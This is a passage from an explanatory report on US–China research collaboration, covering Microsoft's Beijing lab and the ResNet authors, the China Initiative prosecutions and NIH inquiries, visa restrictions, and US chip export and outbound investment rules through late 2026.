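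The paper also left open why ordinary deep networks trained badly. Bela's *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo* repeats a common explanation, that the learning signal weakens as it passes through many layers. Kaiming He and his colleagues thought this unlikely in their networks because they had checked the signals and found them healthy.

Residual connections are now a standard part of large AI models, including those behind chatbots. Bela reports that an analysis by the journal Nature ranked "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", the paper that introduced them, as the most cited of the twenty-first century, with between 103,756 and 254,074 citations depending on the database. The paper would not be included in a count of joint American and Chinese papers, because it lists only one institution, Microsoft Research. Chinese scientists did the research in Beijing with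 an American company's money, and anyone in the world could read the paper.

All four authors later left Microsoft. Kaiming He joined Facebook's AI laboratory in 2016 and became a professor at MIT in 2024. His page, *Kaiming He*, also lists a part-time post at Google DeepMind. The other three went to Chinese companies. Ren co-founded Momenta, a self-driving technology company, and became a vice president of the electric carmaker NIO in 2020. Sun became chief scientist of Megvii, a Beijing company known for facial recognition, in July 2016. He died suddenly in 2022, aged 45, as Xu (2022) reported in *Chief Scientist at Chinese AI Unicorn Megvii Dies of Sudden Illness*. Xiangyu Zhang also went to Megvii and, according to Gasgoo's *Personnel Changes*, was chief scientist of the AI company StepFun by January 2026. StepFun's chief executive, Jiang Daxin, had spent 16 years at Microsoft.

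### Chinese laboratories in the United States

Meanwhile, Chinese companies were opening laboratories in America, where most of the leading AI researchers worked. Baidu set one up in Sunnyvale, California, in 2014 and said it would spend $300 million over five years. It hired Andrew Ng as chief scientist. Ng was a Stanford professor who had helped start Google's deep learning team, Google Brain.

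The laboratory's main achievement was Deep Speech, a speech recognition system. Earlier systems worked in stages, and engineers designed many of the stages by hand, including dictionaries of how words sound. Deep Speech used a single neural network to turn recorded sound into text. Its second version, in 2015, handled both English and Mandarin with much the same design, although the languages sound very different and Mandarin has thousands of characters. Baidu gained technology for its phone services and published the method, so American competitors could use it too.

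People left this laboratory as they did Microsoft's. Dario Amodei, who worked on the second version, later co-founded the American AI company Anthropic. Another contributor, Tony Han, became chief scientist of Baidu's self-driving unit and then co-founded the Chinese self-driving company WeRide, according to the Milken Institute's *Tony Han*. Ng left Baidu in March 2017.

Tencent, which owns China's largest messaging service, announced an AI laboratory near Seattle in May 2017 and chose Dong Yu, a speech researcher from Microsoft, to run it. That October Alibaba announced an international research programme with American sites near Seattle and in Silicon Valley. The telecoms company Huawei had done research in the United States since 2001 through its subsidiary Futurewei. In 2012 a congressional committee warned American firms against doing business with Huawei, but the committee was concerned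 mostly with the security of telephone networks, and the research continued.

Chinese companies were hiring established experts in America, while Microsoft had largely trained its own in Beijing, partly because few people in China had the skills it wanted in 1998. By 2014 Baidu could find those skills in Silicon Valley, sometimes among people who had learned them at American companies.

### Google leaves and returns

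Google continued research in China after losing its market there. Kai-Fu Lee left Microsoft in 2005 to run Google's Chinese operation. Microsoft sued to stop the move, and the companies settled. In January 2006 Google opened a Chinese search site that left out results the government had banned. Google argued that a censored service was better for users than none.

In January 2010, Google announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and had tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. It said it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, and in March it began sending visitors from its Chinese site to an uncensored one in Hong Kong. Baidu, already the market leader, took over most of Google's share of searches. Google kept engineers and advertising staff on the mainland.

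In December 2017 Google announced an AI research centre in Beijing, although China blocked its search engine and email. It was to be headed by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor then working at Google, who had led the creation of ImageNet. Li noted that Chinese authors produced a large share of the research in leading AI journals. Microsoft had wanted both talent and customers in 1998, but Google had few consumer products it could sell in China, so talent must have counted for more.

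### Who gained

Critics of these arrangements say that American companies trained their country's competitors. *Microsoft Aided an Adversary’s AI Ambitions*, a 2025 commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, notes that several leading engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had worked at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. It also accuses Microsoft of passing on knowledge and tools that strengthened China's armed forces and surveillance, and of complying with censorship.

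The evidence for the first charge is strong, and much of it comes from Microsoft and its former staff, who are proud of the thousands of people who passed through the laboratory. Some of those people might otherwise have made their careers in the United States, where most Chinese doctoral graduates stayed, so the usual reply that talented Chinese students would have succeeded anyway is not a full answer. Lee persuaded one early recruit, Tong Xin, to put off a research post in Canada and come to Microsoft first. Ya-Qin Zhang and Hongjiang Zhang already had good jobs in America when they left for Beijing. The laboratory therefore probably helped China keep talent and win some back.

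Microsoft's laboratory is linked to surveillance mostly through the people who worked there. Wang recounts that Hongjiang Zhang once told Kai-Fu Lee that everyone in the facial recognition business had some connection to Zhang, because he had been the first person at the laboratory to work on face detection. Sun later led research at Megvii, which the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. These careers show that skills from Microsoft reached surveillance companies, but not that Microsoft built surveillance systems for the Chinese state.

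The most specific evidence of a military connection came in April 2019, when the Financial Times identified three papers from the previous year that Microsoft's Beijing researchers had written with people from China's National University of Defense Technology, which the armed forces run. One described how to reconstruct a person's surroundings from the light on their face, and outside experts told the newspaper that this could aid surveillance. Microsoft answered that the work was basic research and complied with American and Chinese law, and that publication let everyone benefit.

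That answer is reasonable about the papers. The fundamental research exclusion covers company research meant for publication, and a Chinese military laboratory could have read the papers without any help from Microsoft. But while a reader of the residual network paper could copy the method, they would not get the years of close supervision that had prepared Ren and Zhang to help invent it.

The companies' broader defence is that research abroad brought benefits at home. MIT Technology Review published this argument in 2004, citing the Beijing laboratory as an example of how foreign talent could create new products and jobs for American firms. Microsoft's own list of products supports the claim about products. The laboratory's effect on American jobs is harder to measure, and a company's profits do not necessarily benefit the country as a whole.

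By 2024, Microsoft was restricting the laboratory's work on facial recognition, synthetic media and quantum computing, according to the New York Times article *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (2024). The company also refused to hire or work with students and researchers from universities with ties to the Chinese military, a policy that would have ruled out the three papers from 2018.

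## Prosecutions, grant investigations and visa bans, 2018 to 2022

By 2018 many American officials no longer believed that the benefits of joint research to the United States justified the benefits to China. President Donald Trump's National Security Strategy of December 2017 described China as a rival trying to displace the United States in Asia, and said that competitors such as China stole American intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It also said the administration would consider limiting visas for science students from certain countries.

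Two Chinese policies had helped change their minds. One was Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that China's cabinet published in 2015. It covered ten sectors, including chips, aircraft and robotics, and aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 percent of core components and materials by 2025. The other was military-civil fusion, the policy of moving technology between civilian institutions and the armed forces, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015. This policy made it harder for an American professor to assume that a partner at a civilian university was doing only civilian work. Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in *Picking Flowers, Making Honey* (2018) that the Chinese armed forces had sponsored more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to study abroad since 2007, and that some had hidden their military ties.

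Other cases involved proven espionage. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for a university in Nanjing to invite an engineer from GE Aviation to give a talk. Xu wanted the company's designs for jet engine fan blades. Belgian police arrested him in April 2018, and an American jury convicted him in 2021. In 2018 another jury convicted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, of spying for China. Two more former intelligence officers then pleaded guilty to related charges. One of them, Ron Hansen, had taken money from Chinese agents for several years, according to Defense One's *China’s Spies Are on the Offensive. Can the US Fend Them Off?* (2019).

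In its *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, listed 152 suspected incidents, 74 percent of them from 2010 to 2020. It cautioned that the rise may partly reflect better reporting, because the U.S. government had become more willing to blame China publicly.

The best-documented cases involved government secrets or company technology. University laboratories mostly do research for publication, and the Corson panel had judged them a minor source of leaks to the Soviet Union. But the Justice Department's new programme included universities from the start.

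### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 and named research laboratories and universities among the targets of Chinese espionage. The initiative set priorities for prosecutors but created no new crimes. According to ASEE Prism (2022), the Justice Department pressed all 93 US attorneys and 56 FBI field offices to look for cases.

To charge economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that someone had stolen a trade secret to benefit a foreign government, which is difficult when a laboratory publishes its results. They therefore charged many academics with wire fraud or making false statements, usually arguing that a professor had obtained American research money by hiding from a university or federal agency that they held a Chinese post or grant. These charges did not require evidence that any technology had gone to China.

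The Justice Department never said exactly which cases belonged to the programme, so the best record comes from journalists. MIT Technology Review's database, as summarised by The Daily Northwestern (2025), contained 77 cases and at least 150 defendants by December 2021, and about three quarters of the cases had not led to convictions. This figure makes the programme look somewhat worse than it was, because some cases were still in court and some defendants were hackers or officials in China whom American police could not arrest. The charges are more informative. The magazine found charges under the Economic Espionage Act in only 19 of the 77 cases, while 23 concerned "research integrity", mostly failures to disclose ties to China. Research integrity cases made up about half of the new cases in 2020.

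Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. This does not by itself prove bias, because Chinese agencies do try to recruit people with family or professional ties to China. A study by the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, provides better evidence. It found that prosecutors used the Economic Espionage Act disproportionately against people with Chinese backgrounds, yet won convictions against them much less often than against other defendants (Guo, 2021, *US unfairly targeting Chinese over industrial spying, says report*). If prosecutors had applied the same standard of evidence to everyone, conviction rates should have been more similar. However, the study covered trade secret cases, and most of the accused professors faced other charges.

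### Anming Hu and Gang Chen

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first of these academics to stand trial. He had a contract with Beijing University of Technology, which paid him about $4,700 a month for at least two months' work a year. An FBI agent began investigating him on suspicion that he belonged to the Thousand Talents programme. Hu denied it in April 2018, and the agent believed him. But Hu had mentioned his NASA grants, and the eventual charges relied on the Wolf Amendment, which bans NASA from working bilaterally with China. The FBI admitted at the trial that it had watched Hu for two years after he refused to spy for the United States, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*.

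The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on all six counts. Varlan gave two main reasons in his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (2021). The first was that fraud requires an intent to harm the victim, and NASA's own investigator testified that the agency had received the research it paid for. The second was that there was too little evidence that Hu knew the ban applied to his post in Beijing. His contracts mentioned China and Chinese-owned companies, but not universities. When he drafted his first NASA proposal, in 2016, he attached a letter from a collaborator at the Beijing university, which someone hiding the connection would be unlikely to do.

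Hu had still answered "no" on six forms that asked whether he worked for another organisation. Even this evidence was ambiguous, because two months' pay came to about $9,400 and the university's policy gave payments above $10,000 as an example of a conflict of interest. AP's *University of Tennessee at Knoxville reinstates professor acquitted of ties to China* (2022) reported that the university took Hu back in early 2022 with tenure and $300,000 to restart his research.

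Agents arrested Gang Chen, an MIT engineer who studied heat transfer, in January 2021 for allegedly leaving ties to China out of an application for Energy Department funding. Close to 200 people signed a colleague's letter in his defence within days, and MIT said it would pay his legal costs, according to The Wire China. On 20 January 2022, a judge dismissed all the charges before trial after prosecutors concluded that they could not prove them, Will Thomas of the American Institute of Physics reported. Energy Department officials had told prosecutors that the application had not required Chen to list the ties. Chen returned to his laboratory at MIT but moved away from semiconductor research towards fluid dynamics.

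### Franklin Tao

The case against Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, began when a visiting scholar who was angry about the authorship of a paper threatened to report him to the FBI as a spy unless he paid her $300,000. He ignored her, and she reported him. The FBI found no espionage, but it found that Tao had not told Kansas about a prestigious Chinese professorship he had won at Fuzhou University.

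Tao clearly understood the problem. He asked a colleague about splitting his time between two universities but said the other one was in Germany. He then set up a research team in Fuzhou, left the disclosure section of his annual university form blank, and spent most of the following months in China. However, prosecutors never produced a final employment contract.

Prosecutors brought ten charges against Feng Tao and dropped two before his trial in March 2022. The jury convicted him on four and acquitted him on the other four. The trial judge threw out three of the convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Tao meant to deprive anyone of money or property. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit reversed the remaining conviction, for making a false statement, in July 2024 (*United States of America v. Feng Tao*).

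The appeal depended on whether the blank form was "material", meaning that it could have influenced a government decision. Tao submitted it in September 2018, after the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation had already approved his grants, and the university never applied for more on his behalf, so there was no funding decision left for the form to influence. The dissenting judge considered the form material because the agencies would want this kind of information when awarding grants. The majority's reading protects researchers from prosecution over forms that no agency would act on, but it also benefits someone who hides a second job until after the grant is awarded.

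Tao has not got his job back. He sued the university in 2025 and again in July 2026, alleging discrimination and retaliation, and took a post without tenure in Arizona in April 2026, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Former professor sues KU after university accused him of Chinese espionage* (2026).

### Charles Lieber

Prosecutors had a much stronger case against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who was not of Chinese descent. They said that Wuhan University of Technology had agreed to pay him up to $50,000 a month under the Thousand Talents programme. Lieber had lied about this to federal investigators and had not declared some of the income. A jury convicted him of false statements and tax offences in December 2021. In 2023 a judge sentenced Lieber, who had lymphoma, to the two days he had already spent in prison and six months of house arrest, and fined him $50,000.

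On 28 April 2025 Lieber moved to Shenzhen, where he now directs a state-funded institute that develops electronic brain implants. Reuters (2026) found that he has his own machine for printing tiny circuits; at Harvard he shared such equipment. He has access to a research centre with 2,000 primate cages. He also holds a chair at Tsinghua University, according to Times Higher Education's *US academic convicted over China ties joins Tsinghua University*. Brain implants can help paralysed patients move, and Chinese military scientists have studied them as a way to sharpen soldiers' thinking. The American military was also interested, and had put more than $8 million into projects Lieber led at Harvard.

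Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Reuters that Lieber was "Exhibit A" for the weakness of American legal tools. Lieber had gone to work in China despite his conviction. But his crime was lying, and his sentence did not bar him from working in China once it ended. A judge even let him travel there in 2024 for "employment networking". The prosecution may have made the move more likely, since few American universities would hire a chemist with a criminal record. John Donoghue, a neuroscientist at Brown University, gave Reuters another reason for the move: experiments on primates face fewer obstacles and get more money in China.

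### The National Institutes of Health inquiries

Many more scientists lost their jobs through a less public process at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In August 2018, NIH director Francis Collins warned more than 10,000 institutions that foreign governments were trying to exploit NIH-funded work. Officials then compared scientists' declarations in grant applications with their published papers. An acknowledgment of a Chinese funding agency, or a Chinese university listed as the author's second address, could reveal an undeclared grant or post. Officials also looked for reviewers who had passed confidential grant applications to colleagues in China.

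NIH gives its grants to institutions, so it wrote to the scientist's employer to ask for an explanation. The employer had to investigate its own professor, knowing that NIH could demand money back or withhold future grants. At a large medical school, that could put hundreds of other projects at risk. There was no trial, and the scientist had little scope to appeal to NIH because the decision was formally the employer's.

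Jeffrey Mervis reported in *Pall of suspicion* (2023), an investigation for the journal Science, that NIH had asked institutions about 246 scientists, according to the agency's own figures. Of these scientists, 81 percent identified as Asian, and 103 had lost their jobs, several times the number of academics whom the Justice Department charged. Institutions had found no breach in only 14 cases, and NIH could cite this as evidence that its suspicions were usually right, but a breach could be anything from a second laboratory in China to an unpaid title missing from a form. NIH did not set out in detail what scientists had to declare until July 2019. It called this a reminder of existing rules, though many universities had not read the rules that way.

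### Proclamation 10043

On 29 May 2020 Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student or exchange visas. It applies to people who have studied at, worked for or received funding from a Chinese institution that supports military-civil fusion. It exempts undergraduates, permanent residents and people in fields that the government considers irrelevant to the policy. The State Department decides which institutions count but has not published a list, so applicants may not learn that the proclamation applies to them until a consular officer refuses them a visa.

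The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation by September 2020. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the about 19,000 new graduate students who came from China each year to study science and engineering. President Joe Biden left it in force.

Unlike the fundamental research exclusion, which depends on whether research is open, this rule depends on who takes part. Under the proclamation, a graduate of the Harbin Institute of Technology, which has close links to the defence industry, may be unable to join an American project even if the team will publish everything. Supporters can argue that open research also trains people, and that a visa decision is the government's only chance to act beforehand. Joske's findings partly support that argument.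 But the university a student attended is a crude guide to what they will do, since many graduates of such universities have had no part in weapons research.

Catching people who had hidden military ties proved difficult. In the summer of 2020 the FBI arrested several visiting Chinese researchers and accused them of concealing military service on their visa forms. A year later prosecutors dropped five of these cases shortly before trial.

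### Why the programme ended

On 23 February 2022 Matthew Olsen, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division, announced the end of the China Initiative. By then a judge had acquitted Hu and prosecutors had dropped the charges against Chen. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that grouping cases under one country's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department treated people with ties to China differently. He had also heard that the grant cases were frightening scientists and damaging American research. He wanted an approach that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

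Olsen did not admit to bias and said genuine security concerns had driven the department's work. His division would supervise academic cases and weigh the evidence of intent and materiality, where the cases against Hu and Tao were weak. It would also consider whether a civil or administrative penalty was enough. Researchers who voluntarily corrected earlier omissions would be less likely to face charges.

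Supporters credit the programme with drawing attention to a real threat, and Olsen agreed. He listed four recent espionage prosecutions and thefts of semiconductor technology and of seeds developed for medical use. The seed theft was probably the work of Weiqiang Zhang, whom a Kansas jury convicted in 2017, before the programme existed, so prosecutors evidently did not need it to win that kind of case. In *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, Darren Tromblay (2025) argues that Chinese espionage is systematic, and that insiders, including people recruited through talent programmes, do the most damage. That is a reason to investigate undisclosed contracts, even if most turn out to be harmless.

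Andrew Lelling, the prosecutor who had charged Chen, still thought the original policy was sound but wrote in November 2021 that it had "drifted", according to WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists*. He wanted the department to shut down parts of it to avoid needlessly discouraging work with Chinese partners.

*Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*, by the law firm Dechert, predicted that investigations would continue without the label. The NIH inquiries and the visa ban did continue, and some members of Congress have since tried to revive the programme.

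### Effects on scientists who stayed

Joint papers by American and Chinese researchers peaked in 2017, before any of these measures began, so national totals are a poor guide to the measures' effects. Several research teams instead followed individual scientists, using a method called difference-in-differences. This means comparing the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar, unaffected group over the same period, and attributing the difference to the event.

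In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 6,926 scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with colleagues in China between 2009 and 2013. They matched this group to 13,685 scientists whose foreign co-authors had all been in countries other than China. Before 2019 the two groups were similar in field, career stage, funding, output and citations.

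From 2019 to 2023, scientists with Chinese collaborators received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than they would have if their funding had followed the comparison group's trend. They were also more likely to stop publishing. Li and colleagues counted scientists as having left research if they published nothing for three years in a row. At the end of 2021, 92 percent of those with Chinese collaborators were still active, compared with 95 percent of the comparison group, a difference of about 200 people. Scientists of Asian descent made up 56 percent of those with Chinese collaborators, but 64 percent of the ones who left.

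The direction of the funding result is more certain than its size. The team analysed the logarithm of each person's yearly funding, and the averages are low enough to suggest that many scientists had no grant in many years. Zero has no logarithm, so any such analysis has to adjust the zeros, and the choice of adjustment can change the percentage considerably. The number of federal grants also fell, which supports the direction of the result.

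Many scientists changed topics in response. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the journals cited in a scientist's new papers with those cited in earlier ones. The average shift was small, but scientists who moved further from their old work lost less funding. This pattern did not hold for junior researchers or for scientists of Asian descent, whom the team identified from their names. In high-risk fields such as nanotechnology and particle physics, those who changed topics lost even more funding. The team called a field high-risk if an unusually large share of its scientists had stopped publishing, so the category is partly defined by the harm it is used to explain. Scientists also did not change topics at random, and those with secure jobs and good contacts may have found it easier both to move and to keep their grants.

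This design cannot isolate the effect of the China Initiative. It removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as the closure of American laboratories in 2020. But the pandemic probably harmed people with Chinese partners more, because China kept its borders almost closed until January 2023. The trade war, the NIH inquiries and the new visa rules also came at about the same time. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to geopolitical tensions.

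Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, came closer to isolating the effect of one measure, the NIH inquiries. They studied more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021, and again compared those who had collaborators in China to those who had collaborators elsewhere. After the inquiries began, the output of the scientists with collaborators in China fell relative to that of the others, especially when the researchers weighted papers by citations. The fall was larger in fields that had relied more on NIH money and worked more with China. A general disruption of travel to China would not obviously produce that pattern, so the inquiries probably caused some of the decline. But the pandemic also affected medical research in unusual ways, and it is not possible to separate the two effects completely.

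In *Does Chinese research hinge on US co-authors?* (2023), Philippe Aghion and colleagues examined researchers in China who had previously worked with Americans. After 2018, the average quality of their papers and co-authors fell relative to those of comparable researchers. The decline was largest for the most productive researchers and those in fields that Americans dominated. They also wrote less with Americans and moved towards more basic research. If the aim was to slow Chinese science, this was a modest success, but American scientists suffered losses as well.

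### Fear and departures

None of these studies shows directly why American scientists received less money. Reviewers may have turned them down, or they may have stopped applying. *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, supports the second explanation. They surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent said they now avoided applying for them. About 72 percent of all respondents said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had felt pressure to leave the country, though 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. People who were already worried may have been more likely to respond, so the survey may overstate these concerns among Chinese-American scientists in general.

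Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on published papers to count scientists of Chinese descent who had started their careers in the United States and then left. The number rose from about 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent. Departures grew faster after 2018, which fits the survey, but this part of the study had no comparison group. The pandemic and a rise in attacks on Asian Americans also gave people reasons to leave.

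Jobs in China also drew scientists away from the United States. Lieber's institute belongs to the Shenzhen Medical Academy of Research and Translation, whose founding president, the structural biologist Nieng Yan, left Princeton in 2022. Reuters identified at least six other scientists, all born in China, who had moved to the academy from American institutions. The city government raised the academy's budget by nearly 18 percent in 2026, to about $153 million. Some of these scientists might have returned to China for such support even if nobody in the United States had investigated them.

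## Chip controls, investment rules and the retreat of company laboratories, 2019 to 2026

While prosecutors were investigating individual scientists, the Commerce Department began to restrict companies. Its main tool was the Entity List, which officials created in 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to weapons programmes. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury can add an organisation by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

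Exporters usually need a licence to send a listed organisation anything covered by American export rules, including ordinary goods that other Chinese customers can buy freely. For many listed organisations, officials refuse licence applications by default. Published research falls outside these rules, so an American professor can still write an open paper with a colleague at a listed company, but needs a licence to send that colleague an American circuit board.

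Institutions often restricted collaboration more than the law required. In May 2019, within two weeks of Huawei's addition to the US Entity List, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers barred the company's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban days later, after the Commerce Department confirmed that peer review was allowed.

### Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii

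The Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to its Entity List on 16 May 2019, citing criminal charges that the company had evaded American sanctions on Iran. Huawei denied the charges. Google had to stop supplying its app store and other services for new Huawei phones, which badly hurt Huawei's sales outside China. Huawei's American research arm, Futurewei, cut more than 600 of its roughly 850 jobs that July.

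At first Huawei could still design its own chips and have them made in Taiwan by TSMC, because a chip made abroad was generally not an American export. In 2020 the Commerce Department ended this by extending its rules to chips made abroad for Huawei with American software or equipment, which every advanced chipmaker used. TSMC stopped deliveries that September. Huawei's revenue fell 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold its budget phone brand, Honor. But in August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and by 2024 its revenue was almost back to the 2020 level.

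In October 2019 the department listed 28 more Chinese organisations over the abuses in Xinjiang, including the leading facial recognition companies Megvii and SenseTime. Megvii objected that only about 1 percent of its 2018 revenue had come from Xinjiang. The listing hurt the two companies less than Huawei's listing had hurt Huawei, since they mainly sold software to Chinese customers. SenseTime told investors that the restriction applied only to its Beijing subsidiary. In December 2021 the Treasury Department barred Americans from buying SenseTime's shares, but the company raised about $740 million in Hong Kong later that month.

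### The October 2022 chip controls

The Entity List restricts exports to named buyers, who can get around it by setting up new companies. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department instead restricted exports of a class of chips, and of the equipment for making advanced chips, to all of China. It also barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the month before that in some technologies the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The previous aim was to stay a couple of generations ahead.

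Officials needed a measure of how useful a chip is for AI. They chose one now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The 2022 rule covered chips that had a processing performance score of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Connection speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded by making versions of its best chips for China that calculated just as fast but had slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, one of these chips. The model, released in December 2024, performed nearly as well as the best American models.

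By then the H800 was no longer legal to export. In October 2023 the department had dropped the test of connection speed, added a limit on performance per square millimetre of chip, and extended the controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the new rules. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, less than half the limit. But its very fast memory makes it good at running models that are already trained. In December 2024 the department restricted sales of that kind of memory.

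### Reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration changed its mind, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, whose total processing performance is nearly seven times the H20's. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes the official reasons: Trump promised benefits to American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, expected controlled sales to strengthen American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive,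 had spent months lobbying for the change.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such exports, but now consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory that moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's competing MI325X scores about 20,900, so the limit looks as if someone drew it to include that chip. An exporter must show that:

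- American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders;
- sales of the product to China will not exceed half of its sales in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory has tested samples from the shipment;
- the buyer will keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely.

The US government also takes a share of the sales. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the rule covers only exports from the United States, so chips bound for China must enter the United States first. They would then presumably incur the 25 percent import duty that Trump proclaimed the day before the rule took effect, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

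In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish licensing figures for chip sales to China. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that exporters applied to ship more than 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department approved 879,000. Kessler had told Congress in July that "very few" had shipped. About 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as companies linked to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said that this cast doubt on whether the department had seriously reviewed the security risks. He spoke of chips "sent" to these companies, but the figures are for approvals.

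Much of the delay was on the Chinese side. Beijing restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive since Huang resigned the week before, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but had stopped shipping them, and she did not explain why.

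### The rules in force in December 2026

The day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department released a rule to address a gap in the controls. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could often rent time on one in Malaysia or Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in China or owned from there. The same applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo.

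Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips. Few university projects would use that much computing at once, so the rule mainly affects companies that train large models. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, so a Chinese online shop can still rent chips abroad for that purpose.

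Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also formally repeals a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but that was never enforced. That system included the only American export control written specifically for the trained parameters of AI models.

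The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with existing limits on shipments. It also says, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The timing suggests a political motive too, since Congress was pressing the administration over smuggled Nvidia chips.

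Under the January policy, exporters can still apply for a licence to sell the H200 to China, but Nvidia is not shipping the chip and Beijing is limiting imports. Officials still refuse licences for more powerful chips by default. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the new rule took effect but left their differences over chips unresolved, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

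### Limits on American investment

Export controls do not stop American investors from funding Chinese research or giving Chinese start-ups advice and contacts along with money. President Biden ordered limits on such investment in August 2023. The Treasury Department's rules, which took effect on 2 January 2025, cover Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI.

The rules ban investment in companies that develop AI systems solely for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, or any AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. For systems trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, the investor only has to notify the Treasury. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each active parameter and each token, or word fragment, of training text. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 ×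 10²⁴ operations by this estimate. Unless another part of the rules applied, an American could therefore have invested in DeepSeek provided they notified the Treasury, though the company got its money from a Chinese hedge fund.

The rules also apply to joint ventures and some new subsidiaries, so they might bar an American company from opening a laboratory for large AI models in Beijing today. When the Treasury proposed the programme, it said it did not intend to cover research collaboration between universities.

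Biden's order relied on emergency powers, and a later president could have revoked it. In December 2025 Congress put the programme into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence bill. The act added supercomputing and hypersonic technology to the technologies covered and gave the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations. The existing rules apply in the meantime.

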